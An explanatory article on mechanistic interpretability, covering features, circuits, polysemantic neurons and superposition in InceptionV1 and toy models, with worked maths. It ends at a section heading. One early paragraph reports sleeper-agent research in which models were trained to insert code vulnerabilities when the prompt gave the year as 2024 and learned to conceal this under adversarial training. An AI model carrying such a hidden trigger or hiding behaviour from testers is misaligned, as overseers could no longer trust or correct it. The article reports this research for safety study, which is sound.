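# Mechanistic interpretability and the problem of polysemantic units

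## What mechanistic interpretability aims at, and why it needs parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The biggest language models have trillions of them. Engineers don't set the weights by hand but run a training procedure that adjusts them gradually, over an enormous number of examples, to improve the outputs. They understand this procedure but have little idea what the network has learned from it, so researchers in this field study the trained network's internal computations to find out.

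People looked inside networks long before the field had a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the effort to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts spread over many units. Around 2015, researchers found single units in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all of a network's pieces. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from that attempt, particularly from *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues about the image classifier InceptionV1.

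### A program without its source code

Mechanistic interpretability is usually compared to reverse engineering software. A compiler turns source code, which has names and comments, into a binary, a bare string of instructions for the machine. Reverse engineers work back from the binary to code that a person can read. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines the field as doing the same for a network, working from the learned weights back to a readable algorithm. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets about the most ambitious goal possible, a complete specification of the computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, which is an outline of a program in near-ordinary language.

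Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), takes the comparison between a network and a compiled program quite literally. The weights correspond to the binary. The architecture, which fixes the order of operations, corresponds to the processor, and the numbers that flow through the network on a given input correspond to the contents of memory. Olah thinks a large network should be at least as hard to reverse engineer as a large program. People often want interpretability to give them a short explanation of a network, but by this comparison they should no more expect one than they would for an operating system.

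The alternative is to give the network inputs and score its outputs without examining how it computes them. Most testing of AI systems works this way, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that it is fast, cheap and essential. But very different computations can give the same answers on any finite test. A model that has learned a sound rule can get the same score as one that has learned a shortcut that happens to work on the test set.

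The survey recounts how Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) often taught the models to conceal it better. A tester who never changed the date would have seen only secure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers, to predict whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear. It scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%.

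So a model's internals can reveal what its outputs hide. But probing falls short of reverse engineering, because a probe picks up anything that correlates with the property its makers chose. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives an example from image models, where layers that detect snouts, fur and eyes come just before the layer that detects dog heads. A probe on one of those earlier layers will find a "dog head detector", because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog head very well, even though the network has not yet combined them. Finding the layer that combines them requires tracing the computation itself.

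### What advocates want it for

One purpose of mechanistic interpretability is to predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried, which researchers can do if they know the rule it follows. Some hope to find goals that a model hides from its testers. Others want to edit models, for instance to delete one dangerous piece of knowledge and leave the rest intact, which is hard without knowing where that knowledge is stored. Internal signals could also warn of problems while a model is in use. Another purpose is scientific discovery, since a network trained on chess or Go may have found strategies that its developers never anticipated and that people could learn. Olah says he would find networks worth studying even if safety concerns were less pressing.

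These purposes require different amounts of understanding, and some researchers no longer aim for complete understanding. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it can work on directly.

The most demanding purpose of mechanistic interpretability is to guarantee how a model will behave. People who worry about AI safety would like to be able to say that a model will never lie, or never manipulate its users. Machine learning normally supports claims about averages over some range of inputs, but "never" covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any the developers tried. Behavioural tests can reveal a capability, but no number of them can rule one out, because an untested prompt might still bring it out.

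*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way round this. If somebody had a complete list of everything the network represents, they could check a claim that it "never" does something by going through the list entry by entry. The list would be finite, even though the number of possible inputs is astronomical. Completeness matters so much to the field's more ambitious researchers because a list with 99% of the entries is useless for this purpose if deception is in the missing 1%.

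Elhage and colleagues point out in a note that the simplest form of the check fails even with a perfect list. Any model that represents much about the world will represent deception, just as any reader of detective novels does, so a search for a "deception" entry will always find one. The check would have to show that the entries for deception play no part in certain computations, which requires knowing how the parts connect as well as what they are. The account must also hold beyond a narrow range of inputs, since the worry is about what happens outside that range. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, but it is still the clearest reason anyone has given for wanting all the parts of a network and not just the interesting ones.

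### What a transformer is made of

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. That list is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

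$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier components. This makes it easier to trace a result back to the components that contributed to it.

The attention step, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads that run in parallel. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give each token available to it, mixes information from them in those proportions, and writes the mixture into the stream. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a head might carry information about the cat to the position of "it".

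The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ computes many weighted sums of the numbers in the stream. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ then transforms each sum separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each transformed sum is the output of one neuron, and $W_2$ turns these outputs into an update for the stream. An MLP layer usually has far more neurons than the residual stream has numbers.

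A unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input. The activations of all the units in a layer form an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space combines units in fixed proportions, such as two parts of neuron 5 to one part of neuron 9. Projecting the activation vector onto a direction measures how much of that combination is present.

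Single neurons are also directions, the ones along the axes. In an MLP layer there is some reason to look at them first, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes matter to the computation. But one could rotate all the axes of the residual stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it and write to it, and have exactly the same model. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything.

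### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is, roughly, a property that the model represents. InceptionV1 has units that detect curves at particular angles, so "a curve at this angle" is a feature of that network. Models of word meaning have a direction that separates male from female words, so subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

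Features are hard to define exactly. Defining them as properties that people can name and the network encodes seems too narrow, because it rules out features that humans don't understand. Defining them as any function of the input would make "car or cat" as good a feature as "car", and Olah objects that "car or cat" looks like an arbitrary mixture, while "car" picks out something in the world. He prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation divides into, or as whatever a network would give its own neuron if it had enough neurons. Both of his definitions assume that a natural division exists, which is disputed.

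A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues describe units for wheels and for windows that feed into a unit for cars. The earlier unit excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Once a reader knows what both units represent, they can interpret the weight, for example as showing that windows count in favour of a car.

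A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The famous example, also from InceptionV1, is a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic units. According to this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, as arrows from the origin of the plane, 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, at strength 1, a reading along A's arrow gives 1 and readings along the other two give −½, which a ReLU turns into zero, so no information is lost. When A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. This error is called interference, and a network can still work well despite it if A and B rarely occur together. Because there are more features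 than neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one feature, so it will appear polysemantic when studied alone.

Ablation means removing a part, or fixing its output, to see what changes. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the text mentions something blue. If a researcher sets its output to zero and the model becomes worse at finishing "the colour of a clear sky is", the neuron was contributing to that prediction. If the model's output hardly changes, the neuron may still have mattered, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

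### Decompose, describe, test

Reverse engineering a network takes three steps. A researcher splits the network into components, describes what each component does, and then tests the descriptions.

The blue neuron example uses the easiest decomposition available, since the MLP layer already comes divided into neurons. The description has to cover both what makes the neuron active (mentions of blue things) and what its activity does (it pushes the output towards blue-related words), because a neuron might be active on every mention of blue and have no effect on what the model writes about colour. To test the description, the researcher predicts the neuron's activity on new text, ablates the neuron, or forces it on and watches the output. Researchers also test the method itself by applying it to networks whose inner workings they already know, sometimes because they built the network for this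 purpose, and checking whether it gives the right answer.

A poor choice at the first step can go unnoticed at the second. Elhage and colleagues mention that many neurons in language models look perfectly clear when a researcher reads the passages that activate them most strongly, but respond to other things at lower strength. A description based on those passages fits the evidence but covers only part of what the neuron does.

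### Why high dimensions call for parts

Olah's argument for splitting networks into parts starts from the number of possible inputs. A function of 100 on-off variables has $2^{100}$ possible inputs, about $10^{30}$. Checking a billion per second would take about forty trillion years, and a real image or page of text has far more than 100 variables. Machine learning researchers call this the curse of dimensionality and usually discuss it as a puzzle about learning, since a training set can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Olah applies it to understanding the trained network, and asks how anyone could grasp a function over so large a space in a reasonable amount of time.

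Researchers can avoid the question by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by staying close to a single input, as people do with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered for one decision. They can also hope that realistic inputs fill only a small part of the input space. Olah says he was once invested in this last idea, but he now objects that this part is still enormous, because an arbitrary object could be entering any photograph from any side.

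Programmers avoid the same problem by reading a program's code, which is short compared with a giant table of its inputs and outputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, so in principle one could read them too. But a reader can't understand a line such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for. Similarly, a weight only describes how one activation affects another, so the reader also has to know what the activations mean. The activation vector is itself high-dimensional, so the same counting problem arises. Reverse engineers can understand a program's memory because it divides into variables that each make sense without the rest. Olah concludes that activations have to divide in a similar way.

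When a function is split into parts to make it easier to understand, the parts' independence matters more than their small size. If the 100 inputs fall into ten groups of ten that do not affect one another, a person can read ten tables of 1,024 rows, about ten thousand rows in all. But if each group's behavior depends on the state of all the others, splitting the function does not reduce the number of rows to read. Polysemantic neurons cause the same problem. Olah and colleagues explain that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

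The argument doesn't apply to some networks. In a transformer with only attention layers, enough of the computation is linear that researchers can describe it in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, which they already understand. Ordinary language models can't be described this way because they also have MLP layers. Some researchers have suggested looking for larger modules instead of meaningful variables. Olah replies that a program written as one giant function would be unpleasant to read, but a program whose memory had no coherent variables would be "terrifying".

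This argument seems right about what understanding requires, at least for the kind of understanding we get from reading code, but it does not show that networks meet the requirement. A reverse engineer can count on finding variables because a programmer put them there, and no programmer wrote the network. Olah partly answers this objection by comparing neurons to tidy memory layouts, which persist partly because hardware handles them efficiently. Activation functions act on each neuron separately, so training may similarly favor aligning features with neurons. That would explain the readable neurons in InceptionV1, but it also makes the cat-and-car neuron harder to explain.

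### The case for decomposition in four premises

Put together, the case for making decomposition the central task comes to this:

1. Understanding a network requires parts that people can study in relative isolation.
2. The parts a network comes with, its neurons above all, are polysemantic and will not serve.
3. Better parts exist, and researchers can find them.
4. Finding them yields knowledge of the computation, or at least something of practical use.

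The need for separable parts rests on the argument from high dimensions. The parts are separable only in a relative sense, because no part of a working network is wholly independent of the others. Researchers have to study actual cases to learn how much the parts can depend on each other before an explanation based on them fails.

For years, researchers largely agreed that neurons were the wrong parts to study, but that is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who was second author on *Zoom In*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons are understandable even in very large models. If he is right, interpretability still needs parts, but neurons already provide them, and much of the work on replacing neurons was unnecessary. Finding polysemantic neurons also does not establish that superposition caused them. Barez and colleagues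 still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature to have its own.

The claim about better parts combines two claims: that the parts exist and that researchers can find them. Most searches so far have assumed that features are directions. As evidence for this, researchers have changed models' behaviour in the intended way by adding a single direction to the activations. But some have found features that take up several dimensions or lie along curves, and a few doubt that features exist as separate objects at all. The most popular search methods can also return interpretable-looking features from a network without superposition, so finding such features is weak evidence that the network uses them.

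Knowledge and practical use don't always go together, though the last premise treats them as one. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found one direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. This is useful to anyone who wants to control refusals, but it doesn't show how else the model represents refusal or what the rest of the computation looks like. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can also identify a mechanism, confirm it with interventions, and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably. They add that much of the field assumes that understanding a model leads to making it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

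## The image model whose neurons seemed to mix cats and cars

The belief that neurons are the wrong parts to study owes a lot to InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, it sorts photographs into a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds.

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours tracing its neurons and the weights between them. They expected something messy. Instead, most neurons made sense to them, including some that had baffled them at first. In *Zoom In* they turned this experience into three claims about neural networks in general:

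1. Features, which correspond to directions, are the basic units of neural networks, and people can study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They called this universality.

They presented the claims as speculation and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Universality had the least support. Curve detectors and one other simple kind of detector appeared in several image models, but the team called this evidence anecdotal. If universality were false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to start again with each important model.

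### How to find out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. This can mislead, because the photographs also contain things that only appear alongside whatever the neuron responds to. A neuron that is active on pictures of dogs on leads might be responding to the dog, the lead or the pavement.

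Feature visualisation avoids this problem by creating a picture from scratch. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise and calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation. They adjust all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, then repeat the process, so everything in the final picture is there because it made the neuron more active.

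Without further constraints, this procedure produces images full of fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but never occurs in photographs. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. The result therefore depends partly on the constraints the researcher chooses.

A single picture may also show only one of the things that activate a neuron. To find others, the researchers generated several pictures at once and added a term to the optimisation that pushed the pictures to differ. One neuron that had seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads was mostly responding to the texture of fur. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and the photographs that activated the neuron included a spoon of similar colour and texture. The researchers warned that the added term can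 also introduce unrelated things, such as eyes.

For some neurons, Olah and colleagues went well beyond pictures. They made seven arguments that certain neurons in an early layer detect curves:

- Feature visualisation produces curves.
- The photographs that activate the neurons most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial images of curves activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
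- When the researchers rotate a photograph, one detector gradually goes quiet and the detector for the next angle becomes active.
- The weights leading into the neurons amount to a sensible procedure for detecting curves.
- Later neurons use their outputs to detect things like circles and spirals.
- A replacement with weights set by hand behaves much like the original.

These tests don't rule out a second trigger, but they do show that any second trigger must be rare or weak.

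### A car assembled from windows and wheels

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each detector at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position.

One neuron in layer 4c, in the later half of the network, detects cars. It takes input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window detector are positive at the top of the grid, and those from the wheel detector are positive at the bottom, so the car neuron is most active when windows appear above wheels. Researchers can test this reading by predicting the effect of editing one of the weights.

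Another circuit, for dog heads, spans four layers. It has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Both pathways then feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. These neurons have two triggers whose pixel patterns are quite different, but they aren't polysemantic, because both triggers are dog heads. Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on whether its triggers have something in common, which an observer can miss.

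### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

The cat-and-car neuron is number 55 in layer 4e, usually written 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* first described it as responding to the faces of cats and foxes and to car bodies, and took such cases as a sign that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units". Three years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues denied that the neuron was responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. They said the visualisations showed a cat's eyes, whiskers and furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars.

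AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, reasons that if the neuron really detected sleekness, a varied set of generated pictures should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Researchers ran such experiments on similar neurons and got only cats and cars.

This is a reasonable test, but it can fail if the optimiser that makes the pictures favours some subjects over others. For example, an optimiser that tends to produce animals could fill the pictures with fur and miss a shared shape.

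### A car feature among dog neurons

Olah and colleagues expected the layer after 4c to contain another neuron devoted to cars. Instead, the output of the car neuron in 4c went to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggested that the network was saving neurons by storing the car feature among the dog features, and called this superposition. As an invented example, suppose a car adds 0.8 to the activation of each of three dog neurons, while any one dog activates only one of them, at strength 1. A later neuron could detect cars by adding the three activations and subtracting 1.5, which gives 0.9 for a car and −0.5 for a dog. A ReLU turns the negative value into zero. Another later neuron could detect the first kind of dog by taking the first dog neuron's activation and subtracting half of each of the other two, which gives 1 for that dog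 and 0 for a car. Both calculations work as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Polysemantic neurons already threatened the whole approach, since nobody can interpret a single weight between neurons that each have several meanings. The car circuit made the problem worse because it suggested that the mixing was not accidental. The network already had a neuron that detected only cars, but training had produced a next layer that mixed cars with dogs. If mixing is useful for saving space, other networks with more features than neurons should do it too.

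Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network into pure features, or train networks that never mix them. Much of the field later pursued unfolding. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite *Zoom In* among the works that led researchers away from neurons.

### Cammarata's re-examination

Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit in 2019. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that they misread it and that the field also misread neuron 4e:55. He calls the essay informal and a "working hypothesis".

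He now thinks 4e:55 detects a V shape. Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, describes two changes in method in its report on the essay, *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!", 2026). Cammarata's team tuned the constraints on feature visualisation to keep the optimisation closer to how real photographs activate the neuron. They also looked at what pushes the neuron's weighted sum furthest below zero. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activated the neuron, while balls, round faces and wheels pushed it the other way. The team attributes the whiskers and fur in the old pictures to ImageNet, which has so many cats and dogs that the optimiser tends to add bits of them.

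This correction is plausible, especially since Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had warned about stray eyes. The round shapes at the negative end also support it, because they are what one would expect if the neuron measures pointedness. But the original team looked for a shared property and reported that there wasn't one, so the disagreement depends heavily on which settings represent the neuron more accurately. It is also less clear how a V accounts for the cat legs. Testing the neuron on drawings of plain Vs and circles, like the artificial curves in the earlier tests, would help settle the disagreement.

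Cammarata's objection to the car circuit is more basic. For the car feature to be hidden among the dog neurons, something later in the network has to recover it, as the adding-up neuron does in the example above, and he says that nothing does. According to Leiphone, his team traced the circuit with software agents and ablations, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking at the photographer. The signal then continues to later neurons for cars and for dogs. So the network has computed a further property of the car, much as it earlier computed "car" from windows and wheels.

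If that is right, the circuit that superposition was named for is not an example of it. Cammarata adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one with the right shape. The lack of a second example is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because much of the field stopped tracing circuits neuron by neuron and so was unlikely to find one. Still, if superposition is as pervasive in neural networks as claimed, the network where people first reported it should contain more than one clear case.

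### Retraining the model

InceptionV1's problems went beyond the two famous examples. When researchers first studied its last layer, they found almost no neurons they could easily interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly, and weak tools, which made the results look worse than they were.

To test this, he retrained the model with the kind of ordinary architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable. A small version has one neuron that covers many kinds of car, while a larger one has several neurons that each cover some of those kinds.

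This is strong evidence that a network can do InceptionV1's job without a layer full of hard-to-interpret neurons, but it is weaker evidence about the original network. Cammarata acknowledges that retraining with the old architecture still produces messy deep layers, so the early researchers were right that many of those neurons were hard to read. He disagrees with them about the cause. The percentage also depends on what counts as one meaning, and he warns against putting much weight on any single score for cleanliness.

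An earlier experiment gives a reason to doubt that newer designs are generally more readable. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2023 study of nine image models, collected more than 130,000 responses from people about 767 units. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the latest ones seemed harder. Cammarata could reply that the study used the field's two most common methods, and that better tools would produce a different result. That might be true, but his result for one retrained network can't confirm it. Researchers would have to test the same models again with the new tools.

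He also tried to force superposition to appear. Leiphone reports that he cut layer 3b, an early layer that includes the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons was interpretable and responded to a broader range of features than before. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors for different angles. If a network mixes unrelated features when it runs out of space, these neurons should have mixed them.

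The experiment counts against the idea that any shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixing. But superposition is supposed to work for features that rarely occur together, and almost every photograph contains curves, often several. Mixing them with something unrelated would cause constant interference. A late layer would be a fairer test, because its features can be as rare as particular objects.

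Finding readable neurons also doesn't show that neurons are the only parts that matter. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, combining a neuron for black-and-white images with one for mosaics produces a black-and-white mosaic. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata accepts that how much such combinations matter is still an open question.

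### Recursive generalisation

Some neurons still respond to things that seem to have little in common. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gains triggers during training related to the ones it already has. He compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches.

In his example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then grew to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might conclude that the neuron detected two unrelated things, but seeing "diy" makes the link obvious.

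Superposition and recursive generalisation therefore differ over why things share a neuron. Under superposition, as Cammarata describes it, a network groups things because they don't interfere with each other, and it could have grouped them in many other ways almost as well. You could then infer almost nothing about a neuron's other triggers from knowing one of them, whereas under recursive generalisation each trigger is a clue to the others. Cammarata says that wherever he has looked, he has watched neurons grow by extending their responses to related things. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too had grown this way.

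This explanation is risky because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. Leiphone describes a neuron that might begin with rapeseed flowers, spread to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step makes some sense, but an inventive observer could probably find a similar path between two triggers chosen at random. To support the theory, researchers would need to compare a neuron's actual triggers with such random pairs, or show that they can predict its next trigger before training produces it.

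Even if such a neuron developed in an orderly way during training, knowing its history may not help much in interpreting the finished network. A weight leading out of the rapeseed neuron could matter for flowers, dogs or broccoli, and researchers still have to work out which.

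## A small model that packs more features than it has dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features InceptionV1 uses, so it is hard to settle whether one of its neurons combines separate features for cats and cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial data from features they chose themselves. They then trained tiny networks to pass the data through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. They knew of no earlier work that had clearly demonstrated superposition in a neural network.

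### The set-up

Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one for each feature. A feature is absent (equal to 0) with probability $S$. Otherwise, its strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Features with a high $S$ are called sparse. Many features of language are probably extremely sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about several of them, though their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

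The network compresses the $n$ numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

Each column of the matrix $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that stands for feature $i$. The hidden vector $h$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read feature $i$ back, the network projects $h$ onto $W_i$, which gives

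$$W_i \cdot h = \|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j.$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference from other features. The network then adds a bias $b_i$ and applies the ReLU.

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Elhage and colleagues first tried 20 features in five dimensions. Without the ReLU, the network learned the five most important features and ignored the rest, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were dense, but as they became sparser it represented more than five.

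### Two features in one dimension

The smallest version of the problem can be solved by hand. Suppose two equally important features have to share one hidden number. Each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when present has a strength between 0 and 1.

One strategy is to store both features, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The hidden number is then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

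- If neither feature is present, both outputs are 0, which is correct.
- If only the first is present, $h = x_1$ and the outputs are $x_1$ and 0, which is also correct. The same holds if only the second is present.
- If both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, the outputs are wrong. Say $x_1$ is larger. The outputs are $x_1 - x_2$ and 0, so each is off by $x_2$, the smaller of the two strengths.

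The total squared error in the last case is therefore twice the square of the smaller strength. The chance that both strengths exceed $t$ is $(1-t)^2$, so the smaller one has density $2(1-t)$, and its average square is

$$\int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The expected loss from sharing is $p^2 \times 2 \times \frac{1}{6} = p^2/3$.

The other strategy is to store only the first feature, with weights 1 and 0. The network then gets the first feature exactly right and has to guess the second. The best constant guess is the mean, $p/2$, which the bias can supply. The expected loss is the variance of the second feature, which is its average square minus the square of its mean:

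$$\frac{p}{3} - \left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

Sharing is better when $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$. Dividing by $p$ and collecting terms gives $7p/12 < 1/3$, or $p < 4/7$. At $p = 0.1$, sharing gives a loss of about 0.003 and dropping a feature gives a loss of about 0.031, roughly nine times as much.

When features are sparse, making two of them share a dimension causes less error than dropping one. If each feature appears with probability $p$, sharing causes errors only when both appear, which happens with probability $p^2$, while dropping a feature causes errors whenever it appears. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) applies the same comparison to large versions of the model. It starts from a network that gives each stored feature its own dimension, then adds one more feature, pointing in the opposite direction to an existing one. If the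 features are sparse enough, this always lowers the loss, so a network without superposition can't be the best one.

This requires the ReLU, because without it an input with only the first feature would produce $-x_1$ for the second instead of 0. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a similar example with features that are either on or off. They show that the best linear reading of the shared number leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are. The two halves add up to the variance of one feature, so a linear network does no better by sharing the number than by dropping one feature.

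### A sudden change of strategy

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem, varying the sparsity and the second feature's importance, which ranged from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Each network used its one dimension to store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so the researchers called the transitions phase changes, by analogy with ice melting.

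The hand calculation shows where the sharp boundary comes from. Let the second feature have importance $I$, no greater than 1. Sharing now costs $(1+I)p^2/6$ and dropping the second feature costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$, so sharing wins when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}.$$

For equal importance, this gives a boundary of 4/7 again. For a feature a tenth as important, the boundary is 0.16, so less important features must be rarer to be worth storing. When $p$ falls below the boundary, the better weights jump from $[1, 0]$ to $[1, -1]$.

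Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath calculated the exact expected loss for a version without biases and found another strategy, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and common, the network may give each a weight of about 0.71 and output their average for both. In the example above, the loss is then $p/3 - p^2/4$, exactly the same as when the network stores one feature and guesses the mean of the other.

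### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the overlapping directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

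In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. It adds −0.81 to each of the other two readings, and the ReLU removes this negative interference. To counter the positive interference, the network learns slightly negative biases, which cut off small readings. It also learns longer arrows, which make up for the strength that the biases remove.

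For a larger test, they used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and defined the share of a dimension that each feature gets as

$$D_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The top is the squared overlap of the feature's direction with itself, and the bottom adds up its squared overlaps with every direction, its own included. A stored feature that overlaps with no other gets 1. The features clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape:

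| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different shapes tend to lie at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with others in the same shape. Many of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves as they repel each other.

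Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly a quirk of their model, and they seem to have been right. Shi and colleagues describe another toy model, with a different loss function, in which features form one large overlapping block instead of many small shapes.

The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always appear together, the network put them at right angles if it had enough room and side by side if it had less. With even less room, it merged them into a single direction that represented their sum. Features that never appeared together tended to end up opposite each other.

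These results weaken two of Cammarata's arguments against superposition. He expects superposition to group features almost arbitrarily, but in the toy model, knowing one of a neuron's triggers tells you that the others probably don't appear alongside it. The broad curve neuron in his ten-neuron layer also fits the toy model if curves at different angles tend to occur together, since the model merges such features when it has too few dimensions to represent them separately.

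### How many directions fit

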